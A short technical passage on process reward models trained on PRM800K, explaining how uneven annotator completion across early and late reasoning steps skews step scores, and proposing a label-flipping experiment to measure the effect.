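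Lowering the cut-off to 30% fixes this if annotators finish all kinds of step equally often, because the order of the scores is unchanged. It isn't enough if they finish some kinds less often. For example, if they judge 90% of early steps but only 30% of late ones, a late step that is certainly wrong scores 30%, while an early step with an even chance of being wrong scores 45%. No single cut-off can correct this, because the model has partly learned where annotators stop reading.

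Nobody has yet measured this effect on PRM800K, but a small change to the experiment by Lee and colleagues could do it. Instead of flipping labels at random, researchers could change only "incorrect" labels to "correct", mostly in the later steps, and compare the resulting models at the same number of wrong labels.
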